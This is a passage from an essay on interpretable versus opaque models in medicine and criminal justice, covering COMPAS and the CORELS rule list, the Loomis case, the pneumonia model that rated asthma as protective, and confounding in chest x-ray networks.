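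Another problem is that the labels recorded who had been convicted or was wanted, so even a perfect score would show only that the network's results matched the decisions of police and courts. More testing against the same labels could never show whether those decisions were right. An interpretable model trained on these labels would have the same defect, though people might have become suspicious sooner if they could see it adding points for the curve of someone's mouth.

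Durán therefore asks for three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a sound connection with scientific knowledge and expertise, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. The demand for scientific knowledge is hard to reconcile with the case of aspirin, which doctors were right to prescribe before they had a theory of how it worked. Durán accepts that the indicators can conflict but offers no rule for weighing them. A regulator would need one, because an opaque medical model usually has good test results without a good theory behind them.

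He also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place but not another. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. A hospital in Seoul couldn't rely on the system's American reputation, although disagreement with doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

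Hatherley objects that reliabilism helps a doctor who disagrees with a model only if one of them is known to be more reliable, which is hard to establish. A model might be right for 90% of all patients and the doctor for 85%, while among patients with kidney disease the model is right for 65% and the doctor for 80%. A patient with kidney disease belongs to both groups, and the figures for kidney disease seem more relevant to her. But if she is also over 80 and diabetic, there may be too few patients like her to give a dependable figure.

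*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, which means that a person and a model together do better than either would alone, as one more indicator of reliability. This is worth measuring because in most hospitals the doctor and the model work together. But a team's good record doesn't establish whom the doctor should believe in a particular disagreement. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a paper that makes the related point that a doctor may be justified in believing a reliable system's recommendation and still need to assess it further before acting.

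### Whether doctors may prefer a model they can read

A hospital might try to satisfy everyone by testing a black box thoroughly and adding an explanation. Boris Babic and co-authors have criticised this approach in health care, and Hatherley cites them to support an objection Rudin also makes, that such explanations are only approximate. Hatherley adds that some explanation methods have produced reassuring accounts even for untrained networks. A doctor persuaded by such an account would trust the model more without having any more reason to. Both sides of the dispute can use this criticism, since someone who agrees with London can take it as a reason to spend the money on trials instead.

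Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard answer London directly in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, beginning with what doctors will use. In interviews they cite, some medical practitioners wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, but others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine themselves. For the second group, understanding why the system flagged an area could matter more than its accuracy. Experts are also prone to reject algorithms they find opaque, even after seeing them perform well. If doctors ignore the more accurate model, patients gain nothing from its accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard think this gives designers a reason to build interpretable models even if the doctors are merely prejudiced.

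They go on to argue that the doctors may be right, because an accurate prediction helps patients only if people respond to it well. A less accurate model that doctors interpret well could do more good than a more accurate one that they misread. On this view, always putting accuracy first could also be a lethal prejudice.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would choose a model by its AUC. It is weaker against London's full regime, because a prospective trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the system. If opacity leads doctors to ignore good advice, the trial should show a smaller benefit. But a developer has to decide which model to build before the trial, when nobody knows which will help more. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard would allow black boxes, but they claim that accuracy alone can't settle the choice, and London's fourth step implies much the same.

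### Software that changes after the test

Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that developers often update software to keep up with changes in patients or equipment, whereas an aspirin tablet contains the same substance as the tablets in the trial. Hatherley describes systems that receive occasional updates and others that learn continuously from new data. If two hospitals update their copies separately, patients with identical symptoms may get different diagnoses.

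An update can make a model more accurate on average and still cause problems for the people who use it. Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 patients and the new one is right about 920. The update may have corrected 70 of the old mistakes and introduced 50 new ones. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 850 out of 900, or about 94%. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version will now trust the new one in 50 cases where it fails. Hatherley cites research in which people working with a model became much less accurate after an update, then recovered as they learned how the updated model behaved.

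He calls the problem "update opacity", meaning that experts can't explain why the new version gives a different answer from the old one on the same case. They could explain such a change in a scorecard. If the invented hospital raised the points for each emergency admission from two to three, its staff would know immediately whose scores would rise.

A regulator can deal with part of this by requiring a minimum compatibility score, which testers can measure without understanding either version. It can also forbid updates, but then the model slowly goes out of date. Repeating a clinical trial after every update would be impossible for a system that changes every other day. London's fifth step calls for continuing audits but doesn't say how large a change should require repeating the fourth. For software, that threshold may matter as much as the original trial.

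### Whether people are owed reasons

A government can learn from a trial of a model whether adopting it does more good than harm overall, but not whether the model was right about a particular prisoner. Even if the model is right 90% of the time, she may be among the 10% it gets wrong, and she may think that whoever keeps her in prison owes her a reason for the decision as well as evidence that the model is usually right.

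London acknowledges that explanations help people hold experts to account for avoidable errors and help protect them from domination, which in political philosophy means being subject to someone's arbitrary power. He argues that medicine can serve these purposes with a rule that confines each model to tasks on which researchers have shown it to be accurate. Such a rule would protect patients as a group from untested models, but it wouldn't help an individual patient discover a mistake in her own case.

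A patient may not mind much if her doctor relies on a model nobody can interpret, because they both want her to recover and she can usually refuse the treatment. A prisoner can't refuse a parole decision, and the authority making it may have aims opposed to her own. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report a study with citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings. This suggests that conclusions about medicine may not carry over to courts, though it is limited evidence about what people want and doesn't establish what they are owed. Testing is also harder there, because nobody can observe whether someone kept in prison because of a high score would have offended if released.

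Some of what she is owed doesn't require a readable model. If her file lists three arrests and she has had one, officials can correct the entry and rerun the model, even if it is a black box. To catch that error, she needs to see the facts they fed into the model, but not how it combines them. However, she can't object to the use of a factor unless she knows the model uses it.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a decision, from a justification, which shows why the decision was a good one. The 1928 parole scorecard came with a complete explanation. But the parole board would still have had to justify counting recent immigration against a prisoner, and evidence that immigrants reoffended more often would not have settled whether that was fair.

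## Recidivism scores: COMPAS and a three-rule model

The best-known modern successor to that scorecard is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to American courts, prisons and jails. According to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, the company developed its general score to predict an arrest for a minor or serious offence within two years. A second score predicts violent crime. Both run from 1 to 10, where 5 to 7 means medium risk and 8 or more means high. Judges see the scores when setting bail and sentences, and New York's parole board sees them when deciding whom to release.

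An official fills in a questionnaire of 137 items, partly from records and partly by asking the defendant. The program combines related answers into subscales and adds these to the defendant's age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, take the formula for the violence score from the company's own guide. With a separate label for each weight, it is:

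score = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocation and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

This is hardly more complicated than the invented hospital's scorecard. COMPAS is a black box because Northpointe keeps secret both the weights and the way it turns answers into subscales. Rudin thinks, based on the documentation, that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company published it.

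### A model with three rules

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a model that anyone could read would predict as well. Rudin was one of the team. They used records from Broward County, Florida, on 6,907 people who received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014, and counted a person as reoffending if prosecutors charged them with a new crime within two years. Their program, CORELS, produced this model:

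1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The last line is the default, so the model has three rules. For a hypothetical 22-year-old man with two prior offences, the first rule doesn't apply because he is over 20. The second does, so the model predicts arrest and ignores the rest of the list. His lawyer can see at once that the prediction depends on his age and his number of prior offences. If one of the offences belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting the record changes the prediction to no arrest. The prediction also changes when he turns 24, even if nothing else changes.

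The lawyer can also object to the rules. The model predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will be arrested, but not a 19-year-old woman with three. Rudin, Wang and Coker have since said that they don't recommend using a model like this one, and that its advantage is that people can criticise it.

### How the program proves that a list is the best

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score on the objective described earlier, which for rule lists is:

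R = (share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

For the Broward data, Angelino and colleagues set λ, the penalty for each rule, at 0.005. A three-rule list that gets 33% of cases wrong scores 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. A fourth rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than half a percent of the cases, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in the training data.

The program chooses its rules from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Since order matters, these make about 1.8 million lists of three rules and 211 million lists of four. CORELS avoids checking most of them by calculating the best score a list could reach given its first rules. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.345, and two opening rules by themselves misclassify 34% of all the cases. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction,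 and every extra rule adds to the penalty. Any list that begins with those two rules must therefore score at least 0.35 (0.34 for the errors plus a penalty of 0.01), so the program can discard all such lists without checking them individually.

The algorithm continues until it has examined or ruled out every list, so the best one it has found is the best of them all. Rudin reports that this took under a minute on the Broward data.

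Rudin's conditional mandate applies only if an equally good interpretable model exists, and the proof can help determine whether one does. It can be used to check a seller's claim that no rule list does well, but only for lists made from the chosen conditions, at the chosen λ, on the training data. Even if the best rule list did badly, an additive model might do well, and a list that is optimal on old cases may not be the best on new ones.

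### How the two compare

Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, built a rule list on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part. The rule lists were right for 66.5% of people on average. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending. The results varied between parts by nearly two percentage points, so the half-point difference means little. Eight other methods, including random forests, differed from the rule lists in accuracy by no more than chance would explain. Even a list that used only age and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

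The two models also make similar mistakes. Both wrongly predict reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones, and both miss actual reoffending more often for white defendants.

The comparison slightly favours CORELS, which learned from people in the same county as those in the test. Northpointe built its general score on people who were awaiting sentence or starting probation. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant makes a related complaint about a different study, in which a two-input model matched COMPAS on the Broward data. The company says the researchers never tested that model on outside data. The three rules haven't been externally validated either, though they passed a held-out test. Rudin and colleagues cite other research that found simple models as accurate as complicated ones on several sets of criminal records, so the result probably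 isn't peculiar to Broward. A county that wanted to replace COMPAS should still test the substitute on its own defendants first.

### One wrong answer among 130

The earlier estimate that 73% of forms contain a typing error assumes that each of 130 answers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that every answer is right is then 0.99^130, or about 27%. With all 137 items, the share of forms with an error is 75%.

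But equivant says that most of these items assess what help a person needs, and that the risk score has "six inputs only". In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a reply to their critics, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of the items. The company may be counting each subscale as one input, while Rudin's team counts the answers behind it. The chance of at least one error is 23% with 26 answers and 6% with six. So the 73% is the share of forms with a mistake anywhere. Far fewer would have a mistake that could affect a particular score, and fewer still would have one large enough to move someone from low risk to high.

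Mistakes do get through, though. Rudin and colleagues found people in the Broward records with long criminal histories and the lowest possible scores. One had a history of cocaine trafficking and battery of a pregnant woman, and scored 1. As they understand the formula, such a low score should be impossible unless someone entered the data wrongly or left some out, but they can't check.

People can still enter the wrong data into a published scoring system. In California, someone entered too short a criminal history into a simple public one, and the court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before his trial. Nobody caught the mistake in time, although anyone with the defendant's record and the scoring rules could have found it in minutes.

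*Code of silence* (Wexler, 2017) describes a letter from Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who found a mistake in his COMPAS assessment. Police arrested him at 16 for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. After 26 years he had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, but the parole board turned him down, and a press account in the AI Incident Database attributes the denial to a high COMPAS score. One of the answers on his form was wrong. When he went back to the board, he still had the same score, and he couldn't show that the error mattered because the company wouldn't reveal how much weight the answer carried.

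Rudin, Wang and Coker conclude that people need to see both their data and how it is scored. That goes slightly further than Rodríguez's case requires, because an official could have corrected the answer and rerun the program without revealing the weights. Rodríguez had no way to make anyone do that. With a published formula, he could have calculated the score himself, without needing the cooperation of the people who had made the mistake.

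A lower score might not have freed him either. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined transcripts for 168 people denied parole in New York, and 85% had low COMPAS scores for risk of violence and arrest. The sample wasn't representative and included only refusals, but it shows that the parole board often decides on grounds other than these scores.

### What ProPublica could not see

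In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used the Broward records to accuse COMPAS of racial bias. Its reporters had the scores and the defendants' records but not the formula, as *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains. They compared the score's mistakes for black and white defendants. They also fitted a regression and found that race was still associated with higher scores among people of the same age and criminal history.

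Rudin and colleagues object that the regression assumed risk scores fall in a straight line with age. To test this, they plotted each person's score against their age. For a person with no criminal record and nothing else to raise the score, only age should matter, so the lowest scores at each age should show what age contributes. They estimate that the general score falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, 0.032 a year from then until 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

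A straight line fitted to a curve like this predicts scores that are too low for the youngest people. Black defendants in Broward are younger on average, so a regression can attribute part of the age effect to race, even if COMPAS never uses race. ProPublica's published regression used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) instead of a straight line, but bands this wide can cause a similar error because the score also falls with age within each one. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. For boosted trees, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it, which they consider little difference. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history.

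Their conclusion is uncertain for much the same reason as ProPublica's. All four of the methods they tried did slightly better when race was included, and they didn't have defendants' answers about work, education or drug use. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about how often people have barely enough money to get by and whether their mother was ever arrested. Only the company knows how much weight such questions carry, but if it is a lot, the score could treat black and white defendants differently without using race directly.

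Northpointe's guide contains an equation that is linear in age, which could mislead anyone who studies the score. Northpointe replied that the equation was an informal description for practitioners. Several teams have spent years arguing about what the formula is, which Northpointe could have settled quickly. A court that wanted to know whether the score penalised people for their race would have had to choose between the teams' guesses.

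Comparing mistakes, however, requires only the scores and what happened afterwards. Reporters found the gap between black and white defendants without seeing inside COMPAS, and the three-rule model has a similar gap even though anyone can read its rules. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by other researchers, argues that ProPublica failed to show that COMPAS itself was biased. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from age and criminal history, since black people in the Broward data had an average of 4.4 past crimes and white people 2.6. With a readable model, people can at least see that they are arguing about whether a court should count youth and past arrests against someone when doing so produces such unequal mistakes.

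### State v. Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man challenged the secrecy of COMPAS, arguing that its use at his sentencing violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The state's Supreme Court rejected his claims, stressing that the score was only advisory and that the judge could decide how much weight to give it. But the court required any report containing a COMPAS score to come with a written list of the score's limitations, including that the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.

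Northpointe points out that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues reply that the defendant doesn't have this access. They also quote the law professor Brandon Garrett, who observed that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. This weakens the court's reasoning. For example, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge can learn from the required warning that she is missing something, but not how to correct for it.

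### What publication does not fix

About 46% of the people in the Broward data faced new charges within two years, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54% of the time. The three rules raise this to 66.5%, which still leaves 335 wrong predictions in every thousand. In defense of COMPAS, equivant says the tool reaches an AUC of 0.70, which the company calls the accepted standard for such tools. At that level, if one person who reoffended is compared with one who didn't, the score ranks the wrong person as riskier three times in ten. Criminal Legal News reports a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which people with no training, given seven facts about each defendant, were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

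These results support Rudin's view that secrecy doesn't improve accuracy here, so the conditional mandate wouldn't make courts' predictions less accurate. They are less encouraging about risk scores in general. Angelino and colleagues accept that justice data don't yet allow highly accurate predictions, but think the scores are useful because no judge can remember a whole database. Rudin, Wang and Coker add that judges without data are also black boxes, and less consistent ones. This is a reasonable argument for testing the scores against judges, but it doesn't show that the scores would do better.

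The data record arrests and charges, which are not the same as crimes. Suppose two men sell the same drug, and police patrol only one of their streets. The man on the patrolled street is more likely to face a new charge, in which case he counts as a reoffender and the other man as a success. His earlier arrests also raise his predicted risk. COMPAS and the three rules both rely on such records, so testing them against the same records can't reveal the error. Rudin, Wang and Coker agree that conviction counts would make better inputs, but they lacked complete conviction data. Using convictions would exclude some arrests of innocent people but would still miss the man who was never arrested.

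### A published score in a randomised trial

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a simpler score that its makers publish in full. It uses age and eight facts about a person's criminal history and missed court dates, and leaves out race and gender. It gives the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the person will fail to appear in court and one for the risk of a new crime, along with a flag for the risk of a new violent crime. Guidelines turn the scores and flag into a recommendation, which the judge can accept, change or ignore.

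*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the score, which made the assignment effectively random. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that the trial ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. In each case the judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the person go home without paying a deposit.

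*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* found, on preliminary data, that showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what people did after release. Tentative evidence suggested that seeing the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky, although the score does not use gender. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone would generally have been worse than the judge's.

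One explanation is that judges already had most of the information. They could see the person's record with or without the score, and they knew other things, such as the person's ties to the community. The study's design could also have hidden some of the effect. If a judge who sees the score in half her cases starts to reason the same way in the rest, the measured difference between the two groups will be too small.

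Even so, this is the kind of trial London asks for in medicine, and few risk scores have been tested in one. The PSA satisfies nearly everything Rudin asks of a model, but a court that adopted it for that reason would have had no evidence that it improved decisions. The trial did not test whether an opaque score would have done better, but it suggests that a rule on risk scores should require evidence of benefit as well as a formula that people can read.

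### Proposed and actual rules

In *A Right to a Glass Box* (*Cornell Law Review*, 2024), Garrett, who teaches at Duke Law, and Rudin propose a presumption that any AI used in criminal cases should be a "glass box", meaning a model that people can fully understand. A government that wanted to use a black box would have to justify it with strong evidence. This is stricter than the conditional mandate, under which someone has to show that an equally good interpretable model exists. Under the presumption, the government carries the burden, so a defendant's failure to find such a model for lack of money or data would not count against him. Garrett and Rudin don't claim that criminal courts should use AI at all.

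Idaho has enacted part of this. Idaho Code's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019) lets the public inspect, audit and test all the data and documents that the builder used to create or validate a pretrial risk tool. It also lets defendants review every calculation behind their own scores. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) calls it the first state law of its kind and notes that companies can't use trade secrecy to avoid it. The law took effect on 1 July 2019 and was still in the Idaho Code in 2026.

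Such a law would let any defendant whose bail hearing used COMPAS inspect it. But it would require disclosure rather than simplicity, so a company could apparently comply by publishing a neural network with millions of weights, which a defendant could review but not understand. It would also cover only decisions before trial, so neither Loomis, who was challenging a sentence, nor Rodríguez, who was challenging a refusal of parole, could have relied on it.

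ProPublica reports that Louisiana has since passed a law that lets a risk score called TIGER bar thousands of prisoners from early release, taking much of the decision away from the parole board. The Wisconsin court accepted COMPAS because a judge was free to disregard it, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a score that decides the outcome. TIGER is based on facts that prisoners can't change and excludes what they have done in prison. Opponents of the law told WWNO (2025) that this may be unconstitutional. Publishing the formula would let prisoners check their records for errors, but those whose records were correct would still have no way to lower their scores.

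## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Hospitals never learn how the patients they admit would have done at home, just as courts can't observe what the people they imprison would have done if released. This problem affected the pneumonia model that Caruana brought up in his debate with LeCun. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the case in full in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

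In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and elsewhere wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had records of 14,199 adults treated in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, with 46 facts about each, such as age, blood tests and chest x-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died. The team trained several kinds of model on 9,847 randomly chosen records and tested the models on the other 4,352.

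A neural network was the most accurate model. A less accurate program produced if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used a model to decide admissions, they might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

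Caruana and colleagues state this explanation as fact. In Caruana's 2017 account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors say only that it is probably right, and add that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and get help earlier. The difference matters because a patient sent home with antibiotics keeps the advantage of coming in early but loses the benefit of intensive care. Neither account estimates how much each factor contributed.

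The team could have fixed the network's asthma error, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received extra care, so the network rated them as low risk too. They chose logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

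Nobody had confirmed that the network rated asthma as protective. The team assumed it did because the simpler program had found the pattern. They could have checked by comparing the network's outputs for the same patient with and without asthma. Anyone can test a black box for a particular fault this way, but they have to suspect the fault first, and the team suspected this one only because they had read the simpler program's rule.

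### A curve for each input

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a generalised additive model. In ordinary logistic regression, an extra year of age adds as much to the score at 30 as at 80. An additive model's curve for age can stay flat up to 50 and then climb. The team's best version also included a few pairs of inputs:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

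The program builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only that input. It then searches for pairs of inputs that account for the remaining errors, and in this case kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs. People can plot every curve and draw every pair as a coloured map. The explainable boosting machine has the same form.

The total score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The baseline score is −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. A 40-year-old woman with asthma gets −0.27 from the age curve, as does everyone under 50. The paper graphs the effect of asthma without printing its value, so this example assumes −0.40. It also assumes that her other inputs add up to zero. Her score is then −2.197 − 0.27 − 0.40 = −2.867, a risk of 5.4%.

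A hospital that treated everyone with a predicted risk below 10% at home would send her home. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. If the hospital deletes the term, her risk becomes 7.8% and she still goes home. If it changes the term from −0.40 to +0.40, her risk becomes 11.2% and she is admitted. But doctors can't tell from the records whether +0.40 is right, because the records include no one with asthma who was treated at home. A doctor can see that the original value is wrong for this purpose without knowing the correct one, so the repaired model needs testing too.

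Removing asthma from the data and retraining would not reliably fix the model, because inputs that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing, could take over its effect. Caruana recommends keeping such inputs so that people can see their effects and edit them.

The graphs also revealed problems that the project had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because whoever compiled the database had entered normal values, those between 40 and 120, as zero. The older rule-learning program was readable too, but Caruana says it never produced a rule about chest pain, so nobody could have noticed that problem by reading its rules.

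### Whether the model was wrong

London denies that the model was biased, because it correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die under the care hospitals were already giving. A hospital could use such a model to find patients who do badly despite standard care and might need more, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide who can go without standard care. He adds that the problem isn't limited to asthma, because every patient in the data had received treatment that depended on their other illnesses. He concludes that the case shows a need to restrict models to decisions for which researchers have validated them, not a need for interpretability.

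Caruana agrees with much of this. He says an insurer estimating future costs should want the asthma effect left in, so whether the model is correct depends on its use. But he thinks people must understand what a model has learned before they can judge whether it suits the intended use.

The project's own papers give London some support. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who describe the rule-learning program in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, warned that using a model trained only on hospital patients means assuming that low-risk patients would do equally well at home. They planned to check this on data that included outpatients. So people could see the general problem without reading the rules, but the asthma rule identified which patients were in danger, which the warning did not.

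London also argues that with fuller data on treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. The model would need records of enough asthma patients who didn't get intensive care, and there would be few if nearly all asthma patients got it. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to collect better data.

London describes Caruana's team as preferring "less accurate but more transparent models". This fits the decision in the 1990s, when the neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression on these records, and 0.86 against 0.77 on another pneumonia dataset. It doesn't fit the 2015 results, which also cover a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

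| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a form of boosting) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The old neural network is not in the table, but adding 0.02 to logistic regression's score gives a rough estimate of 0.863 for it. Caruana says the new model matches the best of the old networks. Rudin's conditional mandate would therefore probably have required the additive model in 2015. In the 1990s, the mandate's effect would have depended on whether the 0.02 gap between logistic regression and the neural network counted as equal performance.

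### What tests would have found

The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients a model classified as low risk. At one setting, the rules that Ambrosino and colleagues tested put 1,521 of the 4,352 held-out patients in that group, and 15 of them died, which met the target. But all 1,521 had been treated in hospital, so their death rate is weak evidence of how many would have survived at home.

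Repairing the asthma fault would also probably have lowered the model's AUC on a held-out test. Most of the asthma patients in the test records survived, thanks to their care, so raising their risk scores would rank more survivors above patients who died. A regulator who went by the AUC would then prefer the unrepaired model. Tests at other hospitals that sent asthma patients to intensive care would miss the fault too, and so would a silent run, because doctors who couldn't see the model's output would go on sending these patients there.

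London requires a prospective trial. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), who compared eight methods on these records in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, also said that researchers should validate such predictions, "preferably through randomized trials". A trial could have exposed the asthma fault, but it could easily have missed it. Suppose the model decides admissions for 1,000 patients and doctors decide for another 1,000, with 50 asthma patients in each group. If 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% die at home, the model causes about five extra deaths. Each group would have about 100 deaths anyway, and chance alone often produces a difference of five. Researchers who looked at asthma separately would see seven or eight deaths against two or three, which is still weak evidence. The project's doctors questioned the rule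 without putting any patient at risk.

Testing on patients whom doctors had already chosen to treat at home would be safer. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) did this in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, using a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes. They derived the rule from 14,199 inpatients, then checked it on 38,039 other inpatients and on a group of 2,287 patients that included outpatients. Seven of the 1,575 patients in that last group's three lowest-risk classes died. This is better evidence about care at home than the original records could give, but it isn't conclusive, because doctors probably kept the patients who worried them most in hospital, whatever their scores.

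### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Testing at other hospitals works better when the misleading link varies between them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest x-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Rudin's example of the word "portable" comes from this study. Labels taken from radiologists' reports marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

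Its scores within each hospital were also much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Many pairs in the combined test compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia with an NIH patient without it, and a network can rank those correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from the two hospitals, partly from a metal marker that technicians put in the corner of the image.

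Zech and colleagues then varied the confounding deliberately. They made training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both places had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. The confounding raised the held-out score while making the network worse elsewhere. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise, but not by nearly enough to explain a gap of 0.26.

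This is good evidence for testing. The researchers found the fault without understanding the network's nearly seven million weights, and a hospital that required testing on outside data would have been warned. But they caution that a model that exploits medical practices common to all hospitals may do well everywhere. The asthma fault is of this type. Another example is the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network could learn to look for the tube, pass tests at many hospitals, and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

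In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee give the same warning about outside data. They used post-hoc explanation methods to find that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounding factors, and these networks failed at new hospitals. So explanations too unreliable to justify a decision about one patient can still help researchers decide what to investigate.

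Researchers can also look for misleading links in the images themselves, though someone has to think of a property to check. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that check whether a property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the covid-19 images from the others. It reports that both properties did so in one public collection but not in three others.

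### What a reader might miss

People reading an additive model can find a fault they didn't suspect, but only if they recognise it when they see it. Caruana says that nobody needs medical training to question the asthma rule. Other parts of the model are harder to judge, such as the age curve, which jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect changes in insurance and activity after retirement. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the data. The graph alone can't show which explanation is right, so they propose training on another sample to see whether the jump persists.

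Readers can also change a part of a model that was right. Surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy, for example, might well have edited a model that showed patients doing just as well after smaller operations.

Large models are also harder to inspect. A doctor could look through the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon, but the readmission model has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues deal with this by listing the terms that matter most for each patient. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk of readmission, the list showed 19 hospital stays in the past year, which is easy to understand. An inspector looking for another fault like the asthma one would still have to check the graphs of thousands of terms. If she sorted them by their importance to the whole model, a fault that affected only a few patients would probably be near the bottom.

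## Breast screening and sepsis alerts: two opaque systems in hospitals

A person could eventually work through the 4,456 terms of the readmission model. Nobody could do that with Transpara, a neural network that looks for cancer in mammograms (x-rays of the breast). Swedish researchers tested Transpara in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone outside Epic, its developer, had tested it properly. That model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

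### How the Swedish trial worked

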